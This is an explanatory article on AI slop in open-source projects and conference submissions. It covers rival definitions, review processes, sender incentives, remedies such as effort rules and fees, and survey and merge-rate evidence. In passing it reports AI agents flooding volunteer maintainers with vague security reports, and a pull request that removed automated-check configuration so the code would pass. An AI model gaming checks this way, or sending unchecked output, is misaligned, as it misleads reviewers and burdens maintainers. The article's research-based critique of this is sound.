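# AI slop in open-source projects and conferences: causes, detection and acceptance rules

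## What is AI slop, and how do projects and conferences accept work from outsiders?

AI slop is low-quality work that someone generates with artificial intelligence and passes on without properly checking it. People first used the phrase mainly for the odd images and filler text that spread on social media. Software developers and conference organisers now use it for code changes, bug reports, talk proposals and research papers from strangers that look competent but turn out to have little substance once somebody has spent time on them.

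Open-source projects and conferences receive a lot of AI slop because both depend on outsiders. An open-source project publishes its source code for anyone to use and change. Outsiders can propose changes to the project, which a maintainer, often a volunteer, accepts or rejects. A conference publishes a call for proposals (CFP) inviting anyone to propose a talk, and a programme committee reviews the proposals and selects the talks.

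### Rival definitions

The developer Simon Willison (2024), in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*, uses "slop" for material that somebody has generated mindlessly and pushed on a person who never asked for it. He notes that not all AI-generated content is slop, just as not all promotional content is spam. This sense of the word is recent. "Slop" meant soft mud in the 1700s and later anything of little value, as Fortune (2025) recounted when the dictionary Merriam-Webster made it word of the year.

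The Australian Macquarie Dictionary's *Word of the Year 2025 Shortlist* (2025) defines "AI slop" as poor-quality material made with generative AI that often contains mistakes and is "not requested by the user". The dictionary's committee and a public vote both chose the phrase as word of the year, according to The New Daily's *Macquarie's word of the year is a load of slop* (2025). Merriam-Webster's definition doesn't mention whether the user requested the content, but adds that it is usually produced in quantity.

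The open-source developer Will McGugan (2026), in *AI_POLICY.md*, defines slop as work that is AI generated "with very little involvement by the human operator". His definition concerns how the work was made, whereas Macquarie's concerns the finished work, so they classify some cases differently. If someone asks an AI model to look for security flaws and forwards its accurate report unread, the report is slop by McGugan's definition but probably not by Macquarie's, since it is good. If a developer works with a model for a week, tests each step and still ends up with a poor design, the result can be slop by Macquarie's definition but not by McGugan's.

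Each definition has a weakness. "Not requested by the user" suits a social media feed, but a project that takes changes from anybody has, loosely speaking, requested them, and a conference with an open CFP has clearly done so. McGugan's test depends on how much attention the sender gave the work, which the recipient cannot see. A maintainer must guess it from the code and its description. A narrower definition that combines the two works better for projects and conferences: work is slop when it is both poor and unchecked.

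Even then, people disagree about what counts as slop. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, a widely used program for transferring data over networks, complains in *ignore the slop* (2026) that some opponents of AI call anything made with it slop. The AI-assisted security reports that curl now receives are typically correct, though far too wordy, and Stenberg doesn't call them slop because the word implies that the content is wrong or misleading. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) argue in *AI Slop and the Software Commons* that the verbosity is itself slop, because it adds reading without helping anyone assess the finding. It does add reading, but Stenberg's usage seems better. A project has to act on a true report, however tedious, but can throw away a false one, and calling both slop hides the difference that matters most to the people handling them.

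In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) doubt that anyone will define slop exactly. They describe typical slop as looking more competent than it is, taking far less effort than it would without AI, and being something people can produce in bulk. Their paper is mostly about popular culture, where they defend slop as worth studying. In a review queue, the appearance of competence does the most harm because it keeps reviewers from rejecting the work at a glance.

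### AI-assisted work, bad work and unreviewed work

Much of the dispute over slop comes from treating all AI-assisted work as unreviewed. LLVM, a project that builds tools for compilers (the programs that turn source code into something a computer can run), lets contributors use any tools they like, provided they read and review everything a language model produces before asking others to look at it. The contributor remains the author and is responsible for the work. LLVM's maintainers would accept, for example, documentation that a model drafted and a contributor checked, edited and posted. *pi-mono*, one of the projects covered in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), also accepts code written with AI, but not slop that the sender has submitted "without understanding it".

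Bad work is much older than AI. In *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, Ashley Wolf, director of open-source programmes at the code-hosting company GitHub, points out that maintainers had long dealt with waves of reports from automated scanning tools. *Feedback after CFP* (2026), from the organisers of PyCon AU, Australia's conference on the Python programming language, lists proposals of one or two sentences, thinly veiled product pitches, and several versions of one idea from the same speaker, all of which a person can write without AI.

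Unreviewed AI work is AI output that the sender has not read or does not understand. Some of it will be correct, but LLVM's maintainers object to it anyway because reviewers have to do the checking that the sender skipped. They call a contribution "extractive" when it takes more effort to review than it is worth to the project. Recipients can find it hard to tell unreviewed AI work from other poor contributions, though. For *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) collected code changes that maintainers had labelled as slop, and they acknowledge that the labels may include clumsy work by beginners.

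Some of their cases are clearer. One contributor to Transformers, a machine learning library, sent a fix for a fault that could not occur in practice, after a tool that scans code for likely errors raised a false alarm. In another project, a proposed change removed the configuration of the automated checks so that the code would pass. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) quotes a mentor who described someone opening a nonsensical AI-generated bug report and then an AI-generated change to "fix" it, which broke the project by deleting large blocks of code.

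The blog post *Please do not use an LLM to create a conference talk* complains of talk proposals with LLM text in the wrong form fields, and of outlines that still contain the instruction "show 3-4 examples", with no examples chosen. These mistakes suggest that the submitters didn't read their proposals through before sending them.

### From pull request to merge or closure

Most outside code reaches an open-source project as a pull request, a proposal to merge a change into the project's code. For example, a stranger might submit one to fix a library that crashes when it opens an empty file.

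An outside contributor first makes a personal copy of the project, called a fork, and edits the code there. According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, anyone who can read a project may fork it if the owner allows forks, and can change the copy without permission. Up to this point, the contributor has put in the time or paid for an AI tool, and the project's maintainers have spent neither time nor money.

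The contributor then opens the pull request, with a title, a description and a line-by-line record of what has changed. Next, automated checks usually build the software and run its tests, which takes hardly any of the maintainers' time. The checks catch code that breaks something the project already tests for, but they cannot show whether the change is worth making. Good tests still help. At curl, maintainers ignore pull requests that fail the tests, and Stenberg speculated in an interview for LeadDev's *Open source has a big AI slop problem* (2026) that this is why slop has troubled curl less in pull requests than in security reports.

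At review, the work passes to the maintainers, who must read the change and judge whether it is correct. Afroz and colleagues note that they must also judge whether it fits the software's design, whether the tests cover it and whether the project can maintain it for years. For the empty file, they have to find out why the crash happens and whether the fix removes the cause or only hides it. A careful contributor reduces this work by explaining the change and including a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new.

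Reviewers then ask questions, and both sides spend time on the exchange if the sender takes part. Some senders paste the reviewer's comments into a model and return its output, so the reviewer is in effect prompting the model through the sender. Others don't reply, and McGugan found that people who send slop never follow up on comments.

If the maintainer merges the change, the contributor gets the credit and the project takes on the upkeep. A maintainer who closes it still has to decide whether to explain why. McGugan feels bad about closing a pull request without comment, but resents spending time on an explanation that the sender will likely ignore.

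### Security reports, talk proposals and papers

Projects handle security reports more privately, since public discussion would tell attackers about a flaw before users had a fix. At curl, reports of serious flaws go through HackerOne, a platform for handling them, to a small group of trusted people. According to LeadDev, only seven maintainers review them. They must understand the code well enough to judge whether a flaw is real, and they cannot ask the wider community for help. If it is real, they prepare a fix and, on the day of the release, publish the flaw as a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) describes how they then make the original report public. If the flaw is not real, they have done much of the same investigation for nothing. Some projects pay for valid reports through a bug bounty, which gives people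 a reason to send doubtful ones.

Talk proposals take a lot of work to review because many people read each one. PyCon AU's *What happens after CFP?* (2026) describes a process in which the organisers remove identifying details from every proposal, and a committee of more than 50 people scores the submissions from -2 to +2 and adds comments. In the first round, which lasts about two weeks, reviewers consider only the proposal. In the second, they learn who the speaker is. The organisers then assemble the programme over a weekend of long meetings and decline most of the proposals. At least 12 people reviewed each proposal in 2026. With a few hundred proposals, that comes to thousands of readings by volunteers, and a proposal written in a minute gets as many readings as one that took a weekend.

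Conferences have a few specialists read each research paper closely. Before that, organisers can desk-reject a paper, which means turning it away without full peer review, usually because it breaks a rule. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, desk-rejects any paper that reveals its authors' identity, because reviewers must not know whose work they are judging. At ICML, another machine-learning conference, an area chair makes sure that each remaining paper has four qualified reviewers and at least three good reviews, then writes a summary judgement and recommends acceptance or rejection. Reviewers check the paper's correctness, read the authors' response and take part in three rounds of discussion. ICLR (2026) reported 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 conference, of which it desk-rejected only 779. Its 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, a little over four each.

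### Effort as a filter

All of these routes rest on an older assumption that making a submission takes enough work to deter most people who do not care about the result. Wolf describes open-source projects that took changes by mailing list, where a newcomer had to subscribe, learn the group's customs, format the change correctly and argue for it. According to GitHub, this did not guarantee quality, but it meant most contributors had engaged with the project.

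According to LLVM's policy, before language models its maintainers would often review every change that came in, simply because posting one was a sign of interest from a possible long-term contributor. Afroz and colleagues analysed a mailing list for open-source mentors, where one mentor recalled enjoying the review of people's first pull requests, mistakes included, because they came from a genuine effort to learn. In another discussion on the list, a mentor wrote that a change used to show what had confused its author, and that now "these gaps are smeared by LLM".

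Other routes had similar filters. A convincing security report needed a reproducer, a piece of code that triggers the flaw on demand. Stenberg writes that building one used to be a really complicated part of the reporter's work, and "now it's just a prompt or two". Detail in a talk proposal was presumably a rough sign of care. PyCon AU's reviewers still mark down proposals with too little detail, but in 2026 they also saw many long, heavily formatted ones that were very likely pasted straight from a model.

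The effort needed to contribute was never a reliable filter. It showed that a sender cared, but not that the sender was right, and scanning tools had already made it possible to submit work with little effort. It also kept out people who had something to offer but lacked the time or confidence to learn a project's customs. Many projects tried to lower the barrier for that reason, first with pull requests and then by labelling easy tasks "good first issue". They had spent years making it easier for strangers to contribute by the time a model could produce a plausible pull request in seconds.

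## Why do people send unreviewed AI output?

People send unreviewed AI output because it takes them little effort and sometimes benefits them. A sender gains from a submission when the chance of acceptance multiplied by the value of acceptance exceeds the effort of making it. Generative AI has cut that effort to minutes for anyone who skips the checking. The effort of reviewing a submission has fallen far less, but senders don't factor it in.

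### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that getting a patch (a small code change) merged is worth ten hours of the sender's time, and that a stranger's patch has a 2% chance of being merged. The expected gain is 2% of ten hours, or 12 minutes. Writing a patch by hand in four hours isn't worthwhile at those odds, because the sender would need a 40% chance to break even. A patch that takes five minutes to generate is worth sending at any chance above 0.83%.

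At a 2% acceptance rate, reviewers read 50 patches for each one they accept. If a review takes 45 minutes, that is 37.5 hours of reviewing. The senders spend a little over four hours on all 50 patches, about as long as one handmade patch takes.

The same arithmetic shows why senders skip the checking. If checking a patch takes 45 minutes, it is worth it to the sender only if it raises the chance of acceptance by at least 7.5 percentage points. Someone who knows the project can probably manage that, but a selfish sender who doesn't will do better by generating nine more patches in that time.

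Real acceptance rates vary, but some are low. Google Summer of Code, which places newcomers with open-source projects, received 23,371 proposals for 1,141 places, enough for about 5% of them, according to Google's *The Journey Begins* (2026). For unsolicited code, Danjou's *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests* repeats an estimate by one infrastructure engineer, Xavier Portilla Edo, that one in ten AI-generated pull requests is legitimate. If his guess is right, maintainers would spend 7.5 hours reviewing for each merge, even if they merged every legitimate one.

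*Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) applies the inequality to scientific journals. Authors in the model have a rough private sense of how good their papers are, and submit to a selective journal when the expected reward exceeds the cost. The least confident author who submits therefore has an acceptance chance of *c*/*v*. If publication is worth five times the cost of submitting, authors don't submit papers with less than a 20% chance of acceptance. If it is worth ten times the cost, the cutoff falls to 10%, so lowering the cost of submitting brings in weaker papers.

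The model also contains a feedback loop. More submissions force editors to overwork good reviewers or turn to worse ones, so reviews become less accurate. Weak papers then have a better chance of acceptance, so more authors submit them.

Unlike journals, software projects have no fixed number of places, and an overloaded maintainer may reject more submissions, including careful ones from strangers. Across 294 projects, Afroz and colleagues found that the share of one-time contributors' pull requests that were merged in 2025 was 18.18% below what the previous two years predicted. Worse submissions or less patient maintainers could have caused the drop, and the method cannot separate the two.

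### What senders hope to gain

Much of the value of a merged pull request is that employers can see it. GitHub shows each user's contributions on a public profile. Neil (2026), a maintainer, writes in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* that recruiters often use these profiles to find and screen candidates.

Contributing to open source to help get a job is older than generative AI. Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck (2024), in *Career Concerns As Public Good*, studied some 22,900 GitHub users who moved to a new place, using data from 2015 to 2021. Those who moved for a job were about 12% more active in open source while job hunting than those who moved for other reasons. The extra work went to projects that other users starred and copied less, a sign that it was less useful to them. It still had some use, so job hunters provided a modest public benefit, but that benefit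 depended on their doing the work themselves.

Employers do not necessarily want a large number of contributions. Saha, D'Andria and Menezes (2025), in *The Open Source Resume*, asked 20 hiring managers what open-source work would earn a student an interview, and had them sign agreements to interview students who met their terms. The managers typically wanted six to ten solved issues of varying difficulty and signs of initiative and teamwork, such as acting on critical feedback, so fifty generated typo fixes would not qualify.

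The managers were describing an ideal candidate, though, and may be less thorough when they have many applications to review. *A Lot of Talk and a Badge* (2023), a study of GitHub's achievement badges, cites earlier interviews in which employers looked only at traces of activity they could verify quickly. A long list of contributions is quick to look at. In any case, senders act on what they believe employers reward.

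Neil describes a contributor who had done almost nothing on GitHub since late 2018 and then sent his project three pull requests correcting spelling and grammar in code comments. Anthropic's model Claude had made the fixes, which were harmless and correct. Neil concluded that the pull requests had nothing to do with the project and closed all three without comment. He admits to some cynicism, and most evidence on motives is similarly limited because it comes from the people who receive the work. Of the 19 passages about incentives that Afroz and colleagues found in online discussions, 18 came from Reddit and blogs and one from the mentors' mailing list. Some commenters suspected people of padding their CVs. Others feared that attackers were building believable profiles to slip malicious code into widely used software later.

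Some people send unreviewed AI output to earn bounties. In *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*, Geerling, who manages more than 300 projects, thinks that people running AI agents against them want quick cash. Anand followed accounts that submit code for bounties and found one asking for $50 payouts by PayPal. People who report security flaws can also get credit, because a published CVE usually names them. They can still get that credit when a project stops paying bounties, as curl did in January 2026.

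Researchers have an incentive to send unreviewed AI output when they are rewarded for the number of papers they publish. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) lists paper mills (businesses that sell fabricated papers), citation farms and institutions rewarded for their publication counts among those who profit from work that passes review without adding knowledge. Ma doubts that better AI alone will solve the problem, because they can keep using poor systems. Better AI also lets one person produce many more papers, each of which somebody still has to verify.

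Speaking at a conference presumably counts on a CV too, and PyCon AU receives disguised product pitches, which suggests that some speakers want to promote their employer. The evidence that people submit AI-written proposals to gain speaking credits is weaker than the evidence for similar motives behind AI-written code and papers.

### Well-meant help and autonomous agents

Many senders aren't seeking a reward. *Guidance for AI-led contributions*, from the content management system Wagtail, notes that people whose entire contribution is generated "often mean well" but don't understand how it is developing or how much effort it takes to review. GitHub also believes that most contributors act in good faith. These people misjudge *p* because the code looks right to them, and they don't know *r*. Removing bounties won't deter them, but explaining what a review involves might.

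An autonomous agent removes most of the remaining human effort, because once it is running, each further submission takes some computing and almost none of its owner's time. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that agents are flooding volunteer maintainers with security reports that lack specific details. Some agents appear to respond to incentives. Anand describes one account that opened two pull requests on a project and then closed both, noting that the bounty programme was inactive because nobody had merged anything there since May 2025.

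Agents can also produce competent work. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) cites a twelve-week experiment in which 936 agents deployed by 35 laboratories produced 936 studies with code and data. In blinded comparisons, the studies scored higher than recent human preprints on experimental rigour, but lower on novelty and significance. Bichler and Gopal therefore distinguish flawed submissions from valid but marginal ones. Neil's spelling corrections were marginal, and automated checks would have let them through.

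### Four levers

The inequality suggests four things a community can do: lower *v*, raise *c*, cut *r*, or admit only people whose *p* is high.

**Lowering *v*** means making acceptance less rewarding. Neil's project now declines to issue CVE notices for some minor flaws, partly because it suspects people of collecting credits. In the worked example, cutting *v* from ten hours to four would make the generated patch not worth sending, but it would drive out careful contributors sooner. Someone who spends four hours on a patch with a 50% chance of acceptance needs *v* to be at least eight hours, whereas the five-minute patch is worth sending until *v* drops to just over four. Many careful contributors also want the fix for their own use, though, and no project can take that reward away.

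**Raising *c*** is better targeted in theory. Adding ten minutes of work to every submission would make the generated patch not worth sending and hardly affect the four-hour one. But it is hard to find ten minutes of work that a model can't do. Demanding more substantial submissions can even make the problem worse. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models an editor who uses the scope of a paper to tell strong researchers from weak ones. As papers become easier to produce, weak researchers can imitate strong ones more easily, so the editor has to demand ever broader papers. Reviewers then have to check the extra material, and eventually no finite amount of their time is enough.

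A submission fee may deter people from sending unreviewed AI output because money is harder to generate than text. *The Price of Submission* (Fourie, 2026) found that 113 of 500 economics journals charge a submission fee, including 68% of the top 50 and 2% of the bottom 50. But a fee at one journal may only lead authors to submit to another. It reduces the total amount of reviewing only if authors give up, try fewer journals or move to journals that ask for fewer reports. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) adds that a fee can price some authors out completely. A quota instead makes everyone choose their best papers, though it leaves no extra room for an author who has several good ones.

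Open-source projects more often ask for effort. Kiwix (2026), a project that applicants can join through Google Summer of Code, considered only those who had submitted at least one pull request, which ruled out 42 of its 64 applicants with little effort. Google's *How to avoid, identify, and quickly sort through AI generated contributor proposals* similarly recommends asking for links to one to three contributions. But such a rule also gives every applicant a reason to send pull requests, which maintainers then have to read. According to Google Summer of Code's *GSoC Community Discussion*, one organisation had to turn off GitHub for a few days because too many were arriving.

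**Cutting *r*** doesn't change how much effort a submission takes the sender, but it can save maintainers a lot of time. If maintainers in the worked example could dismiss each of the 49 bad patches in five minutes, they would spend under five hours for each accepted patch instead of 37.5. In *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs*, ezyang draws on years of handling outside contributions to the machine-learning library PyTorch, and advises maintainers to give a newcomer one chance and to close changes they don't like with a brief explanation. When a patch is sound but needs mechanical fixes, ezyang would finish it with a coding agent instead of waiting for its author.

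For conferences, *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) proposes that authors' peers sort papers by short summaries, and that only the finalists get three full reviews. Sorting ten papers takes about an hour, while one full review takes two. Since 20 people sort each paper, the sorting takes about two hours per paper in total. An acknowledged weakness is that an unsound paper can have a good summary.

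Reviewers who save time by trusting polish also raise the acceptance chances of the work that AI makes easiest to produce. Bichler and Gopal show that a journal improves incentives only while its reviewers' reward for presentation, relative to substance, stays below a threshold. In their model, that threshold falls as good presentation takes less effort, so reviewing habits that used to be harmless can become harmful.

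Admitting only senders with a high *p* has the largest effect in the calculation. When *p* is 50%, reviewers spend an hour and a half per accepted patch. GitHub now lets projects restrict pull requests to existing collaborators, but every collaborator started without a record. GitHub acknowledges that restrictions can fall hardest on first-time contributors acting in good faith.

### Is review capacity a commons?

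Baltes and colleagues describe the problem as a tragedy of the commons. In the ecologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 example, herders share a pasture. Each keeps the whole gain from adding an animal but bears only a small part of the damage to the grass, so they all add animals until the pasture is ruined. Baltes and colleagues argue that the shared resource in software is reviewers' time and expertise. Contributors get faster output and higher contribution counts, while other people have to check the work.

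Hardin's account did not explain how communities avoid this outcome, so Baltes and colleagues turn to the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who documented communities that preserved shared resources by making and enforcing their own rules. They adapt her eight principles to software. For example, projects would require evidence of testing from every contributor, whether or not they declare AI use. Projects would at first return incomplete work, then restrict contributors who keep submitting it.

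Reviewers' time is like a shared pasture in some ways. An hour spent on one submission can't be spent on another. Overuse can also reduce the total time available. In Achim's model, reviewers offer less time when reviewing achieves less. The closest match is probably the Linux kernel's security list, where different people ran the same AI tools and reported the same bugs. Any one of those reports might have been welcome, but according to Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux, together they made the list "almost entirely unmanageable".

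But many senders of slop don't need the project the way Hardin's herders need the pasture. As Neil points out, they don't have to use it or care about it. Someone who sends one generated patch and never returns loses nothing if the maintainers quit. This weakens the case for Ostrom's remedies, which rely on people with a stake in the resource. Those remedies should work better on regular contributors and on employees of companies that depend on a project.

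They should also work better in research. Bergstrom and Gross observe that the same person may both submit and review papers. A conference can therefore make reviewing a condition of submitting, as *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* does by having each submission name a peer who will review on its behalf. A software project can hardly ask an unknown newcomer to review other people's code.

Maintainers can also restrict who contributes, whereas Hardin's pasture was open to everyone. Since 2026, GitHub has let them disable pull requests entirely, but doing so risks reducing the supply of future maintainers.

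The commons in this argument is mainly reviewers' time. In *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) stress that any number of people can use the same software without depleting it. They worry instead that when AI agents choose and assemble packages, fewer users read the documentation or talk to maintainers, many of whom earn their living or reputation from that contact. This can harm a project even if it receives no slop.

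### FastAPI's effort rule

FastAPI, a Python framework for building web services, asks contributors not to submit a pull request if it took less human effort to create, such as writing prompts, than it would take to review. The rule appears in tiangolo's *Contributing*, the guidelines of FastAPI's author, and Melchiorre (2026), in *AI-Assisted Contributions and Maintainer Load*, presented it at the PyCon US conference as FastAPI's. The guidelines allow AI tools, but explain that maintainers can write prompts themselves, which would be faster and safer than reviewing a stranger's output. They compare the way automated submissions exhaust human effort to a denial-of-service attack, which disables a website by flooding it with requests. *Generative AI*, the policy of another Python project, Cookiecutter Django, makes the same comparison.

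In the worked example, the rule blocks the generated patch because five minutes is less than 45. The rule also fits an ordinary sense of fairness. GitHub's *Welcome to Maintainer Month* quotes a maintainer who asked how much time to spend on something that the sender had spent no time on.

Effort is a poor measure of a contribution's value, though. Read literally, the rule rejects a one-line fix for a serious flaw if the contributor found it in ten minutes and reviewers need an hour to confirm it, yet it allows a pointless change that took somebody a weekend. Maintainers also have to guess at the effort, as they do under McGugan's definition of slop, and tiangolo says the team will close pull requests that seem AI-generated. Wagtail found that well-meaning beginners don't know how much work a review takes, so they can't apply the rule reliably either.

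Another of tiangolo's guidelines partly makes up for this. Contributors should start a discussion explaining what they want to achieve, and open a pull request only if a team member asks for one. A maintainer can judge a short explanation faster than a patch, and a beginner finds out whether the idea is wanted before anyone reviews code.

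## How much slop do software projects receive, and what does it cost them?

Nobody knows exactly how many pull requests are slop, because projects have no record of which senders checked their work. Researchers have counted the pull requests that maintainers called slop, asked maintainers to estimate the share, and looked for changes in how often projects merge pull requests. The results differ widely. Fewer than 1% of popular projects have any pull requests labelled as slop, but maintainers in one survey estimated that a quarter of everything they receive is slop.

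### Slop that maintainers labelled

Maintainers sometimes mark a pull request as slop by renaming or labeling it. Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 of the most popular and mature projects on GitHub for pull requests with titles or labels containing "slop", "ai spam" and similar terms. They found 1,959 and removed 173 false matches, such as those from projects where "slop" meant something else. The remaining 1,786 came from 1,074 senders and appeared in only 76 of the 10,000 projects.

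The earliest flagged case dates from July 2024, and for about a year afterwards maintainers flagged at most a handful each month. The count reached 13 in September 2025 and 50 in October. It peaked at 342 in May 2026 and stayed above 320 in June and July, when the data end. Raskin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the growth may reflect the popularity of the phrase "AI slop", since maintainers could have started using it for work they already disliked.

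Half of the 76 projects had fewer than five flagged pull requests. Transformers had 454 and Click, a Python library for building command-line tools, had 291, together about 42% of the total. Most senders had one flagged pull request, but one sender had 52.

The median flagged pull request adds 33 lines, deletes two and touches two files. A few enormous submissions raise the average to almost 1,800 lines added or deleted, more than in 95% of flagged pull requests. Slop doesn't stand out by its size. Raskin and colleagues compare the flagged pull requests with 166,884 that Gousios, Pinzger and van Deursen studied in 2014, before AI coding tools existed, and the median in that earlier set was also two files.

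Maintainers merged only 11 of the 1,786 pull requests (0.6%), compared with 84.73% in the 2014 data. Half of the rejected ones were closed within about six and a half hours. The comparison exaggerates the difference. The researchers found these pull requests through the slop label, which maintainers mostly use on work they are rejecting, so a merge rate near zero is largely a result of that selection. The 2014 figure also includes pull requests from projects' own regular developers, whose work is much more likely to be merged than a stranger's.

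### What maintainers estimate

The highest figure comes from *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (2026), a report by Sam Boysel and Anni Lai for the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports Linux and many other open-source projects. The foundation's research arm surveyed 234 contributors and maintainers. Maintainers estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were slop, or 31% in projects with more than 50 contributors. Fifty-nine percent of maintainers, and 69% of those on large projects, said contributions had grown since generative AI arrived.

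Only 111 people answered the question about slop, according to *Red Hat Funded a Report* (Rudra, 2026), an article on the news site It's FOSS. If individual answers typically differed from the average by 25 percentage points, the margin of error would be about five points either way. How the Linux Foundation recruited respondents matters more than the sample size. It used its own newsletters and social media, and partners such as Red Hat, the software company that sponsored the report. The invitation, *Survey on Generative AI and Open Source Software Development*, offered a discount on training courses for 15 to 20 minutes of answers. Maintainers with a grievance about AI were probably more willing than others to spend that time, although enthusiasts may have been too.

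It is also unclear what respondents counted. Carter's blog post, *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, which shares the report's title, describes the 25% as "low-quality, AI-generated submissions". Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, describes the figure for large projects as changes that are "low quality or AI-generated". Under Zorz's wording, the estimate would include both careful AI-assisted work and poor patches written by hand.

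### Merge rates in 294 projects

A third approach looks for changes in pull requests, without asking anyone what slop is. If projects are being flooded with unreviewed AI output, they should be receiving more pull requests than before and merging a smaller share. Afroz and colleagues tested this on 294 widely used projects that advertise tasks for newcomers. They collected about 1.2 million pull requests and 820,000 issues (bug reports and requests) from 2023 to 2025, leaving out accounts whose names marked them as bots.

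Afroz and colleagues used a Bayesian structural time series, a statistical model that treats a series of weekly figures as an underlying level plus random variation. They fitted it to the figures for 2023 and 2024, then used it to forecast 2025 as if nothing had changed. The estimated effect is the gap between the forecast and the actual figures. Because the model is Bayesian, it also gives a probability for each effect, and they accepted an effect when its probability exceeded 95%. Researchers often improve such forecasts with a comparison group that the event didn't affect, but no such group exists here, so each forecast uses only the projects' own past figures.

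The table gives the difference between 2025 and the forecast. One-time contributors are people who submitted exactly one pull request or issue to a project.

| | All contributors | Recurring contributors | One-time contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests opened | +6.80% | +6.91% | +5.84% |
| Share of pull requests merged | −1.06% | −3.45% | −18.18% |
| Issues opened | −8.12% | −12.40% | No clear change |
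| Share of issues completed | −3.40% | −8.09% | −10.30% |

The 6.80% rise amounts to about 520 extra pull requests a week, or fewer than two per project. Recurring contributors sent about 497 of them and one-time contributors only about 25, which doesn't suggest a flood of submissions from strangers. Some recurring contributors could still be sending slop, since anyone who submitted twice counts as recurring. But much of the rise may be ordinary work by developers who now write code faster. Kibana, Elastic's data-visualisation tool, received an average of 364 pull requests a week in 2024 and 545 in 2025, an increase about a third as large as the estimated excess across all 294 projects.

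The clearest sign of slop is the fall in the merge rate for one-time contributors. Based on the published figures, maintainers merged about 40% of these contributors' pull requests, compared with about half if earlier trends had continued. Even if all the extra pull requests were slop and maintainers rejected every one, the merge rate would have dropped by only about 5.5%, less than a third of the observed 18.18%. Worse submissions or less patient maintainers could account for the rest.

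The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. The mix of recurring and one-time contributors barely changed, so the overall fall in the merge rate should lie between the falls for the two groups. Instead, it is smaller than both. Afroz and colleagues forecast each series separately, so the results don't have to add up, but the mismatch is a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

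They also ran a placebo test that falsely dated the change to January 2024. The model correctly showed no effect on pull requests, but it showed one on issues. Something was already changing how projects handled issues before 2025, so the lower half of the table is weak evidence about AI. Even for pull requests, the model can't separate the effect of AI from that of other changes in 2025, such as GitHub's growth.

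### Why the figures differ so much

The 294 projects received roughly 8,200 pull requests a week in 2025. If a quarter of those had been slop, the weekly total would have been about 2,000, which is more slop than Raskin and colleagues found across 10,000 projects in two years.

This is partly because labels miss most slop. The count includes a case only if a maintainer marked it with one of the search terms. The search can't find slop that maintainers closed without comment or deleted. Seven of the flagged pull requests disappeared from GitHub after Raskin and colleagues collected them but before they read them. The researchers therefore treat their count as a lower bound and don't try to estimate how much they missed.

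Surveys are more likely to overestimate slop, because maintainers remember the submissions that annoyed them, especially if they have just spent an evening on a fictitious bug. Unless the researchers weight the answers, a survey average also counts a project with five pull requests a month as heavily as one with five hundred.

The merge rates are a rough check on both. If maintainers merged none of the slop added to the queue, the merge rate would fall by slop's share of the queue. The 1.06% fall would then mean that slop newly arriving in 2025 made up about 1% of all pull requests, and the 18.18% fall that it made up about 18% of those from one-time contributors. Both calculations attribute too much to slop by assuming it caused the whole decline, and they omit any slop that maintainers merged or that was already arriving in 2024. Still, 18% is fairly close to the survey's 25%. The survey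 asked about "incoming" pull requests, and respondents may have been thinking mainly of those from outsiders.

The merge rates stop at the end of 2025, while most of the labelled cases date from 2026, the year of the survey. The share of slop has probably risen since the period Afroz and colleagues studied. A share of one quarter is plausible for outsiders' pull requests in 2026, but it seems too high for all pull requests in large projects where regular developers write most of the code.

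### Time and burnout

None of these researchers timed maintainers at work, so any figure for hours spent is an estimate. Reviewing the 454 pull requests flagged in Transformers would take 340 hours at 45 minutes each, the review time in the earlier worked example, or 38 hours at five minutes each. The lower figure is probably closer for obvious cases, since flagged pull requests have a median of only one comment. But slop pull requests that look good take the most time, and they may never get a label.

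In the Linux Foundation's survey, 64% of maintainers on large projects said that reviews now take longer. Carter, who leads research at the Foundation, attributes this to submissions that look clean at first but lack proper tests or don't fit the software's design. Burnout was the most common concern among these maintainers, at 63%, with the quality of contributions at 60%, but there were too few respondents to tell from a three-point gap which worries them more. Maintainers on smaller projects were most concerned about code quality.

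Developers' own descriptions help explain how slop wears people out. In *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) analysed 1,154 posts from Reddit and the technology forum Hacker News. In September 2025, they searched for the exact phrase "ai slop" in three Reddit communities for programmers and on Hacker News, and kept 15 sets of discussions. They then identified 15 themes, such as the burden on reviewers and the loss of trust between colleagues. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code first tagged each post with the themes it raised, and one of the researchers then checked every tag and changed 234 of them.

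Reviewers wrote that they were the first people ever to look at the code they were reviewing. One team reported 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers, or five each. At 45 minutes per pull request, each reviewer would spend almost four hours a day on reviews. A developer described an app that a designer had built with AI. The company hired a freelancer to repair it, and he removed more than 90 of its 100 files.

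Several of the complaints came from people at companies where managers had pushed teams to use AI tools. So slop also affects paid teams and can come from colleagues as well as strangers, although a company can tell its own staff to stop. The most common theme, found in 256 of the 978 tagged posts, was the forces that encourage slop, such as cost-cutting and the wish for an impressive profile.

Baltes and colleagues don't claim to measure how widespread any of this is. People who write "AI slop" have already judged what they are describing, and the search would have missed anyone who was content with AI or complained in other words. The researchers also dropped one Reddit thread because it was about using AI successfully. The posts are good evidence of the kinds of harm slop does, but they give almost no indication of how many people it affects.

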